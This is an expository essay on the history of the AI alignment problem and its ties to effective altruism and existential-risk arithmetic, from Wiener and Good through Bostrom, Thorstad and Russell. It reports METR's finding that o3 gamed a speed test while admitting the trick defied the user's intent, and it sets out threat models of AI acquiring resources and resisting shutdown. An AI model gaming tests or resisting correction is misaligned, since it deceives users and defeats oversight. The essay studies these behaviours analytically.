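# Existential risk, effective altruism and the rise of the AI value alignment problem

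## What value alignment, existential risk and AI safety mean

The value alignment problem is how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people want or value. It became widely known largely through people who feared that advanced AI could end humanity. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, or received grants from its donors. Safety engineers and researchers on discrimination also study the dangers of AI, but they use "AI safety" to mean different work. These groups disagree partly about facts and partly about what terms mean.

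### Value alignment

A common small-scale example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Researchers trained a program to maximise its score, and it learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, without ever finishing the race. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses this case alongside the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and had his wish granted literally. In both cases, the stated objective stood in for a goal that was harder to state, and the result met only the stated objective.

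The boat program had no notion of what a race is, but a system that can correctly describe what its user wants may still do something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast piece of code. The code o3 wrote looked up the answer that the scoring software had already computed, and it interfered with the timing. METR then asked ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. METR considers the cheating it saw fairly benign, because it was easy to spot, and allows that a model might treat such tests as a game in which tricks are fair.

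Gabriel divides the problem into a technical part, how to build systems that reliably act on a given set of values, and a normative part, which values those should be. He doubts that the two can be neatly separated, though some people hope to solve the technical part now and add the values later. Much of modern AI learns by maximising a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that maximise a quantity such as happiness but fits less well with rights that nobody may trade away.

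The normative part is harder than it looks even with one user. Suppose a smoker who hopes to quit asks a shopping program to reorder the usual groceries, cigarettes included. Gabriel distinguishes six things the program might align with, and they do not all fill the same basket:

- *Instructions.* The program orders what the list says, however absurd the result.
- *Expressed intentions.* It works out what the smoker meant, and would not buy a hundred cartons because of a typing error.
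- *Revealed preferences.* It goes by past behaviour, and years of receipts favour cigarettes.
- *Informed preferences.* It does what the smoker would want if rational and fully informed. That may mean no cigarettes, although a well-informed person can still want harmful things.
- *Interests.* It does what is objectively best for the smoker, and leaves the cigarettes out.
- *Values.* It does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this. A society that prizes personal freedom might put the cigarettes back in.

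When an AI system has many users, there is also the question of whose values count. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the standard description of alignment, AI that acts in accordance with human intentions or values, leaves this open. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also leave it open in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written for governments. Under their definition, the intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A chatbot that serves its developer's business plan is aligned with the developer's intentions, but possibly not with those of the other groups.

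"Value alignment" is the older and narrower term, for matching an AI system's objectives to human values or preferences. "AI alignment" is now more common and has a broader meaning. It refers to making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers, its users or humanity intend, and writers who use the term should say which of these they mean.

### Existential risk and the systems that might pose it

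The fear of catastrophe concerns AI systems much more capable than one that steers a boat in harmless circles. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues call it hypothetical. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. People disagree about where these thresholds lie, so two forecasts of AGI may be about different things.

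An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in 2002. It includes cases where humanity survives but permanently loses all say over its own future. It deliberately excludes a genocide, a world war or a deep global recession if humanity as a whole can recover. Some scholars find this threshold objectionable and prefer to speak of global catastrophic risks, which include disasters on this smaller scale.

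### Effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then tries to act on the answer. It took its name in 2011. Its supporters give to causes such as global health, farmed animal welfare and reducing existential risks.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. It makes existential risk seem especially important, because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent later generations from existing. People who don't accept longtermism can still fear extinction out of concern for those alive today.

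The rationalist community is a network centred on the internet forum LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members want to reason better and are strongly interested in probability and the biases of human judgement. Preventing an AI catastrophe has been one of their main concerns from early on, and much early writing on alignment appeared on their forum.

The three overlap a good deal, and outsiders often treat them as one. Early surveys give some idea of the extent. *2022 Survey Results* lists LessWrong's 2013 survey as drawing 1,636 responses. That survey found 468 effective altruists, a little under three in ten. An early survey of effective altruism reached 813 people who identified with the movement, and 255 of them, just under a third, had heard of it through LessWrong, more than through any other route. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and people who answer long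 questionnaires on forums are probably more involved than the rest.

Not all effective altruists are longtermists. When the software company AE Studio polled some of them for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents predicted that the community would view longtermism favourably, but their own views were spread fairly evenly and leaned slightly against it. The movement's priorities have also changed. According to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, global health and poverty was clearly the top priority in 2015, but since 2022 only animal welfare and AI risk have risen in priority. Respondents to another survey would, on average, give 29.7 per cent of the available resources to global health and development and 23.2 per cent to AI risks. An effective altruist is thus quite likely to worry about AI, but may well work on global health or animal welfare.

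### Three accounts of AI safety

Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Few would object to this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers often work by a different definition from the one they profess. They identify two narrower conceptions in use, one focused on catastrophe and the other on engineering. Researchers who study social harm offer another account, often under the name of AI ethics.

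On the **catastrophe account**, AI safety is the prevention of extinction or similar disaster from advanced AI. The supposed cause is a very capable system whose goals conflict with human ones. Proponents argue that such a system would tend to acquire resources and resist correction, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Many versions of the account now also include deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help with biological weapons. The typical remedies are alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, and company policies that require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold.

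The **engineering account** takes its meaning of safety from fields such as aviation and rail, where engineers find and control the hazards a system poses in use. The harms of concern are injury to people, damage to the environment and loss of property. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, stresses that a system can cause such harm while doing exactly what its makers intended. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn, while a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross the lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. Khlaaf groups value alignment with the first kind of requirement, which expresses what somebody wants from the system, and holds that it cannot replace a risk assessment. The remedy is to specify the system's operating conditions, list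 the hazards under those conditions, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and add protections.

On the **social-harm account**, AI safety means protecting people from harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, with attention to who holds power. This account attributes the harms as much to how institutions build and use AI, and on whom, as to the software. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and face-analysis software whose error rates differed by race and sex. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares AI safety and AI ethics research, finds that work on labour conditions and the environment is much more prominent in AI ethics. Typical remedies are auditing systems in use, making their owners answerable through rules, and giving the people affected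 a say. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that AI safety frames alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics frames it as one of justice.

These are definitions of a term, and a researcher can work under more than one of them. The problems they cover also share some technical causes. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in the text it learned from.

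### Why the label matters

People can't simply agree to differ about what "AI safety" means, because money and authority go with the name. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's research, and which of them officials consult as experts. A government that wants advice on AI safety and accepts the catastrophe account will invite people who study loss of control, and may overlook someone who has spent ten years studying errors in welfare software.

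This boundary is visible in the policies AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Silva and Oduro report that these policies mostly focus on the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control. Most contain no threshold at which discrimination would trigger a safeguard. They found two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and the AI company Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Silva and Oduro argue that the policies also affect research, because they determine which tests get built, and the tests influence which studies get funded and published. This is plausible, but the contents of the policies alone cannot establish it.

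Official documents on AI safety have also changed which topics they cover. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* included bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left these topics to other bodies, including a scientific panel of the United Nations, but it kept chapters on labour markets and human autonomy.

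A legal definition can determine which systems a duty applies to. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks from the ways AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, including the labour market. The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A simple program that sorts job applications unfairly therefore poses no systemic risk in the Act's sense, however badly it harms applicants, and any protection for them has to come from other rules.

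Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should apply the broad definition literally and count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reason that a field which ranks projects by the harm they prevent will do better than one which excludes some projects beforehand. In their view, work on extinction will still rank first if it really prevents the most harm. The reasoning holds if the field ranks projects well, but real funders and conferences may rank them badly under any definition, and a specialised field may make progress that a broad one would not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imagined research communities, so their case depends on how closely real ones resemble them.

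### Who spread the idea, what it changed, and whether it is true

Three questions about effective altruism and AI are easy to confuse. One is who popularised the alignment problem. Publications, grant records and the careers of the people involved can provide much of the answer.

A harder question is whether talk of extinction changed what people believe. Public concern might have grown anyway as AI became more capable, so showing that the talk came first is not enough. Repeated surveys, or experiments that show different messages to comparable groups, would be better evidence.

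Whether the framing is right depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much attention it should get compared with harms that are already happening. Tests like METR's provide only indirect evidence of the likelihood. How much attention it should get also depends on ethical questions, such as how much weight to give people not yet born.

Silva and Oduro, following the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, trace much of the AI safety movement's intellectual ancestry to eugenics. If they are correct, that would be a good reason to look for blind spots about whose suffering counts, but it would not settle whether a highly capable AI can escape human control. Support from generous people or famous scientists would not settle that question either.

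The origins of a belief matter when someone offers agreement as evidence for it. If a hundred researchers share a fear and all learned it on the same training course, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it separately, though we would still have to answer their arguments.

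## How extinction by machines became a moral cause, 1960 to 2013

### Wiener and Good

The worry that a machine might faithfully pursue the wrong goal is about half a century older than effective altruism. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that programs that learned to play checkers could, after ten to twenty hours of practice, beat their programmers. He used this example to dispute a common assumption that a machine could produce nothing its makers had not put into it and would therefore stay under their control.

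Wiener thought such machines were dangerous because they work fast and follow their instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to direct a nuclear war could only practise on war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country perished. Wiener wrote that when we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

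Wiener's condition leaves two ways to stay safe. People can choose the machine's purpose better, which later became the aim of alignment research, or they can make sure they notice trouble and stop the machine in time, as a safety engineer would advise. Wiener gave the second at least as much space as the first. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient whose muscles work but send back no sensation, and who can't stand up as a result.

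Wiener also expected the brain to stay ahead of machines in some respects for a long time. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen if it did not. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) quotes his argument. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument gives a reason to think improvement could continue, but does not establish how fast, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

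For decades this remained speculation, and people who accepted it disagreed about whether to be afraid. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that humanity might die out. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a similar event for 2045 and looked forward to it. The astronomer Martin Rees compared the belief to the Christian expectation of the Rapture.

### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

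Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI. He thought the first AI able to rewrite its own code would probably improve so quickly that it would gain almost absolute physical power over the world. He then saw this mainly as a reason to get its character right. He called an AI "Friendly" if its actions were on the whole benevolent and good for humanity, and he sketched a design for an AI whose main goal was to become friendlier as it learned.

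The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and concentrated on its risks instead. Burden and colleagues can't date the change exactly, but by 2005 the institute had made it and moved to Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky has since called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. In January 2013 the organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky kept his belief in rapid AI self-improvement throughout, but he seems to have changed his mind about how hard it would be to make the resulting AI friendly.

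Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would need values to follow, so Yudkowsky also had to say whose. In 2004 he proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which the AI should work out what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes only where they agree. On Gabriel's list, this is closest to informed preferences, applied to everyone at once.

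Yudkowsky meant this proposal as a philosophy of design, and nobody could have programmed it. He left open how much agreement is enough, and the proposal gives little help where wiser people would still disagree, as they might about abortion or eating meat. If the AI reports that an extrapolated humanity wants something that actual people find appalling, those people also have no independent way to check whether the report is a moral discovery or a malfunction.

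### Why a superintelligence might be dangerous

The best-known example in this literature comes from Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He imagined a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

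The example combines several claims that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed during the 2000s and early 2010s. They are easier to assess one at a time:

1. *People will build an AI far more capable than themselves.* Good's explosion is one way this could happen. This is an empirical claim about technology.
2. *High intelligence can go with almost any goal.* Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The claim is conceptual, and its purpose is to rebut the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would automatically be kind.
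3. *It is hard to specify a goal that is safe for such a system to pursue.* An AI told to end world hunger might kill the hungry. Bostrom's name for meeting the stated goal in a disastrous way is perverse instantiation. How hard this is to avoid is an empirical matter.
4. *Most goals give a system reason to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist having its goal changed.* Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", and Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. For an ideal planner the claim is largely conceptual. It is an empirical matter whether real AI systems resemble one.
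5. *Such a system could defeat human attempts to stop it.* This is empirical too, although writers of the period often built it into their definition of superintelligence.

If all five are true, building a superintelligence before solving the problem in the third premise would probably end in catastrophe.

Readers sometimes infer too much from the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but one could still be very unlikely. METR's tests of o3 showed that a model can identify what its user wants and do something else, but not which goals a superintelligence would have.

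The third and fourth premises usually rely on a further assumption, that the AI maximises expected utility. Such a system assigns every possible outcome a number, its utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The argument depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose people ask the system to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. Counting again slightly raises the probability of success, and nothing else adds to its utility, so it keeps counting and eventually turns the planet into counting equipment. A program designed to stop at 99.9 per cent certainty would have stopped long before that.

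Burden and colleagues question the assumption. Many AI systems learn by maximising expected reward, but humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously maximise anything, so general intelligence doesn't require it. A training process can also maximise a score while the system it produces merely picks up habits that scored well.

Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI showed in 2015 that even an off switch is troublesome for a true maximiser. The system will resist being switched off if it assigns too little utility to that outcome, and will provoke its overseers into pressing the button if it assigns too much. Making it exactly indifferent gives it an incentive to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. How relevant this result is to other agents depends on how closely they resemble a true maximiser.

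In this literature, making AI safe meant choosing the right goal before switching the system on. Proponents thought there would be no second attempt, so they had little faith in the usual engineering practice of learning from accidents.

### Bostrom's sum

Even if extinction is possible, people still have to decide how much to sacrifice to prevent it. Writers on existential risk drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer that question. In 1984 he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would also prevent the rest of human history.

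In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated the value of reducing extinction risk. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

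Bostrom regarded this as the cautious version. If future minds can run on computers, he estimated, there could be at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he argued, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures multiply out to ten billion times that. He concluded that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called "maxipok". He allowed that there are other moral ends.

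AI appears in the paper as one danger among several, beside advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology. The sum would apply equally to an asteroid.

It also depends on moral assumptions, which Bostrom states openly: lives usually have positive value, their values add up, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person would have existed anyway. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, lists the premises of the general argument as impartiality, aggregation and expected value theory. Many philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions. Some hold that we have no reason to create happy people, however many there might be.

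Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive gives a very different result. Cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves about 80 lives in expectation, while cutting it by one percentage point saves 80 million. Bostrom's calculation therefore matters most to people who think the risk is small or hard to change.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

A decade later, Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepted the moral assumptions for the sake of argument but challenged the arithmetic. Bostrom multiplies 10⁻⁸ by all 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would survive the full billion years. But it could go extinct in any of the ten million centuries in that period. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving them all, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many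 longtermists put the risk for the present century at 15 to 20 per cent.

*High risk, low reward* (2023), also by Thorstad, sets out a simple model of the consequences, in which *v* is the value of one century of human life and *r* is the risk of extinction in each century. Reducing this century's risk by an amount *f* is worth *fv/r*. The table applies this formula to Bostrom's Earth, which holds a billion lives per century.

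| Risk in each century | Expected future lives | Value of cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| None after this century (Bostrom's sum) | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |
| 0.1% | about 10¹² | 10,000 lives |
| 1% | about 10¹¹ | 1,000 lives |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁹ | 50 lives |

The last row shows that in this model, a higher risk makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable, because humanity will probably succumb to something else soon afterwards. This is odd, since people usually cite a high risk as the reason extinction deserves attention. Even a proportional cut is worth no more when the risk is higher, so halving it from 20 to 10 per cent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent.

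Thorstad separately objects to the billion people because fertility has fallen below replacement level in most developed countries. He cites one projection in which, if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Long-range population forecasts are unreliable, but so is the assumption that humanity will fill whatever space it has.

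Thorstad says the best escape is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Much depends on how long the perils last. If risk is 20 per cent per century during the perils and 0.1 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth sixteen centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries, but less than half a century if they last twenty. Thorstad considers the hopes that humanity will grow wiser, or rich enough to buy safety, and finds neither sufficient. In a footnote he leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the perils.

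That is a large omission in the case of AI, and Rendall (2024) criticises it in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Humanity runs the risk of nuclear war every year, but it may face the danger of superintelligence arriving only once. If people survive that, a benign superintelligence might suppress the other dangers too. Rendall puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50, he answered that the figure was his subjective judgement.

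Chappell (2025), in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, argues that a much lower figure would be enough. Suppose we are 99 per cent confident in Thorstad's model and give 1 per cent to the view that humanity, once past the present dangers, will last the full billion years. The cut of 10⁻⁸ is then worth about a million lives, nearly all of them from the 1 per cent. The value falls back to around fifty lives only if we give that view a probability of less than one in a million. So showing that lasting safety is unlikely isn't enough to refute Bostrom's argument.

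One reader objected that this kind of confidence commits Chappell to absurdly tiny risks in later centuries, but withdrew the objection after realising that the expected future can grow without limit even if risk shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. That growth can be very slow, however. If the risk is 1 in 2 in the second century, 1 in 3 in the third and so on, humanity can expect to survive only about seventeen of Bostrom's ten million centuries. If the risks are a tenth as large, it has about a one-in-five chance of surviving all ten million.

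Chappell is right about how expected values work, and Thorstad's model alone can't eliminate the large numbers. But the 1 per cent still needs to be justified. Thorstad has answered that a claim as strong as near-permanent safety needs extensive argument before anyone gives it a probability like that, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over a million centuries. For AI, much of the argument depends on the first premise of the risk argument. People who expect superintelligence see it as both a grave danger and a possible source of lasting safety, so doubting that it will arrive means doubting both. Twelve years after Bostrom's paper, Mathers (2025) raised the matter with effective altruists on their own forum in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*.

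### How effective altruism made room for AI

Thorstad cites an estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life from malaria. At that rate, a donor who accepts Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives for a 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk should be willing to pay up to $500 billion for it, while one who accepts Thorstad's figure of fifty lives should pay no more than $250,000.

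Effective altruism grew out of comparisons of this sort, though at first between charities that help the poor. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they consider most effective. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, later offered career advice. In late 2011 members of the two groups chose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" for an umbrella body, which became a registered charity in 2012 and gave the movement its name.

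People who worried about extinction worked in the same university, at Bostrom's institute. Ord, one of the movement's founders, was himself studying catastrophic risk while asking people to give to the poor. In 2010 he published a paper with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg arguing that when a risk is estimated to be very small, the chance of a flaw in the calculation may exceed the risk calculated. Bostrom used the point in 2013 to show that apparently negligible dangers deserve attention, and Chappell's reply to Thorstad builds on it. LessWrong, which began in the same year as Giving What We Can, brought in others who already knew the argument about AI.

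Effective altruists came to compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. A problem is neglected if few people work on it and little money is spent on it, so that the easiest gains remain. It is tractable if extra effort would solve a fair share of it.

Malaria does well on scale and tractability, because it kills hundreds of thousands of people a year and researchers have tested bed nets in randomised trials. It is less neglected, since governments and large foundations already fund the work. Extinction by AI is almost unlimited in scale if one accepts anything like Bostrom's calculation. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* also argues, without a calculation, that as long as civilisation survives, people will have the chance to solve their other problems. The cause was certainly neglected. In 2011, for example,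 the Singularity Institute's offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

The case was weakest on tractability, because nobody could run a trial on a superintelligence or say what fraction of the problem a year's research had solved. But effective altruists tend to multiply scale, neglectedness and tractability, so a scale of 10¹⁶ lives makes up for a very poor score on tractability. The test is also unreliable on neglectedness, because an empty field scores well whether other people have overlooked the problem or have examined it and decided it wasn't real.

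Under the test, AI risk qualified as a cause and malaria still did too. In 2013 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder of AI safety work, had not yet turned to AI, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would not reach its much larger audience until 2014. A donor who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe could mainly fund philosophy and mathematics about machines that nobody had built.

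## How the value alignment problem got its name and entered computer science, 2014 to 2018

### The phrase before 2014

In 2013 MIRI still called its subject "Friendly AI", and few university computer scientists worked on it. By 2015 some university computer scientists were receiving grants to study much the same subject as the "value alignment problem".

The phrase "value alignment" had already appeared in Shapiro and Shachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002), which used it for a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another whose interests differ. For example, an owner who can't watch a manager all day might pay a bonus that rises with profits. Shapiro and Shachter considered the case where the agent is a machine with so few senses and possible actions that it can't even see the situation as its user does. They identified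 conditions required for trust between the two and proved that these conditions can always be created.

Their abstract does not mention extinction. The paper was part of *Safe Learning Agents*, a symposium of the AI association AAAI, alongside papers on driver assistance, learning in monkeys and mission-critical systems. Hardly anyone cited it.

Sociologists had used the word "alignment" in a similar way even earlier. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* traces this use to a 1976 article on how people's apologies and excuses bring their conduct back into line with what their culture expects. The post reports that a quick look through Yudkowsky's publications found no reference to this work.

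### Russell and MIRI

The phrase caught on after November 2014, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, used it in a comment for the online magazine Edge. He was responding to Lanier (2014), who argued in *The Myth Of AI* that stories about machines taking over add a layer of religious thinking to a technical field. Lanier, also a computer scientist, thought the myth did economic harm, because translation software depends on examples from millions of human translators, and companies that present it as an intelligent being find it easier not to pay them.

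Russell replied that the danger required only that machines make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal, not that they become conscious or malicious. His reason was mathematical. If a system controls many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. A heating system set only to minimise the fuel bill, for example, would let the house freeze. Russell wanted the field to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" rather than pure intelligence, and he thought even fairly unintelligent machines would need this alignment if they worked among people.

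The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge both publicised the comment. The Centre's post, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), mentions that Russell was one of the Centre's external advisers. The 2009 edition of his textbook had already discussed the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI, and his comment credited Omohundro and Bostrom with the more substantial arguments. His support carries some weight because he was a leading computer scientist who had examined those arguments and found them sound, but he had not discovered the danger independently.

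MIRI changed its vocabulary in the same weeks. Drafts of its research agenda used the term "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. In the version it released in December, MIRI called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

People remember the origin of the word differently. MIRI staff recall that Russell suggested it to them in conversation that year, when both were looking for a new name and neither liked Bostrom's "control problem". Yudkowsky's entry *AI alignment* on the reference site Arbital credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". But when asked at a public event, Russell said he had not coined it. These accounts are compatible if Russell passed on a phrase he had met elsewhere, and the 2002 paper shows that the phrase was available. MIRI, in earlier drafts, had also described systems as aligned with their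 programmers' intentions, so there may have been no single inventor.

MIRI soon dropped the word "value". Its staff thought the problem also included confining a system or limiting what it could do, and they didn't want people to think it was only about teaching an AI human values. They also thought "value alignment" could suggest that people and machines each have values and should compromise. Yudkowsky compares alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction. He also objects to the name "AI safety", because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up.

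The new name also made the research easier to promote. One LessWrong reader of Russell's comment remarked that if a subfield about keeping an AI's goals stable were presented separately from the fate of humanity, it would attract companies that cared only about profits.

### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. That November, Edge's editor John Brockman wrote in his introduction to Lanier's piece that the subject was "back on the table" and named the book as one reason. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) attributed recent warnings by the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking largely to the book, and suggested that some critics had probably not had time to read it. But the news report Brockman cites on those warnings dates from June, so the published book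 can't explain all of them.

*Superintelligence* also mattered to people who never read it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of Russell's later *Human Compatible* remarks, half-jokingly, that such a book is important as an object because it proves that eminent people consider the subject worth a book. *Superintelligence* had already served that purpose, but *Human Compatible* served it better because Russell was a famous computer scientist, while Bostrom was a philosopher.

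The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had already begun to recruit computer scientists. On 2–5 January 2015 it brought about 80 AI researchers, business leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico. *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015) reports that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that by the end essentially everyone present had signed an open letter, which thousands more signed later. Conn was writing in the institute's own newsletter about guests the institute had chosen, so opinion in the wider field probably changed less.

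The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which people could support whether or not they feared extinction. It endorsed a list of research topics published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), who also wrote of maximising benefits while avoiding pitfalls. This broad wording helps to explain why so many people signed, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of what they thought of Bostrom's argument.

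After the conference Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme, about $6 million of it for a first round of grants. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover and added $1,186,000. In July the institute announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams. Open Philanthropy described the round as the field's first formal call for proposals and its first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work.

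The winning projects covered topics as varied as the letter's. Three were about learning people's preferences from their behavior, and one, at MIRI, was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others dealt with AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control over weapons. Some strong applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the grants were too small to justify the effort of applying, and that this was partly why deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, later produced the systems that people now most want to align.

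### Machines that learn what people want

Russell's technical proposal starts from a distinction he draws in another essay for Edge. A machine can get better at achieving its objective without making better decisions, because the objective itself may be stupid, such as maximising the number of paperclips. AI researchers had traditionally worked on how to maximise an objective that somebody else supplied. Russell wanted the machine to learn the objective as well.

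One existing method was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and works out which behaviour earns the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. Russell's example is a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning and concludes that the owner values coffee at that time of day. The robot learns how to serve this preference without acquiring it.

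Watching people is an unreliable way to learn their values, because people often act against them, like a smoker who hopes to quit. The robot therefore needs assumptions about how people go wrong, and different assumptions can fit the same behaviour. Russell acknowledges that humans are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and that their values vary between places. He is still fairly optimistic, because there is an enormous record of what people do and how others react, and because companies that sell household robots will have good commercial reasons to solve the problem.

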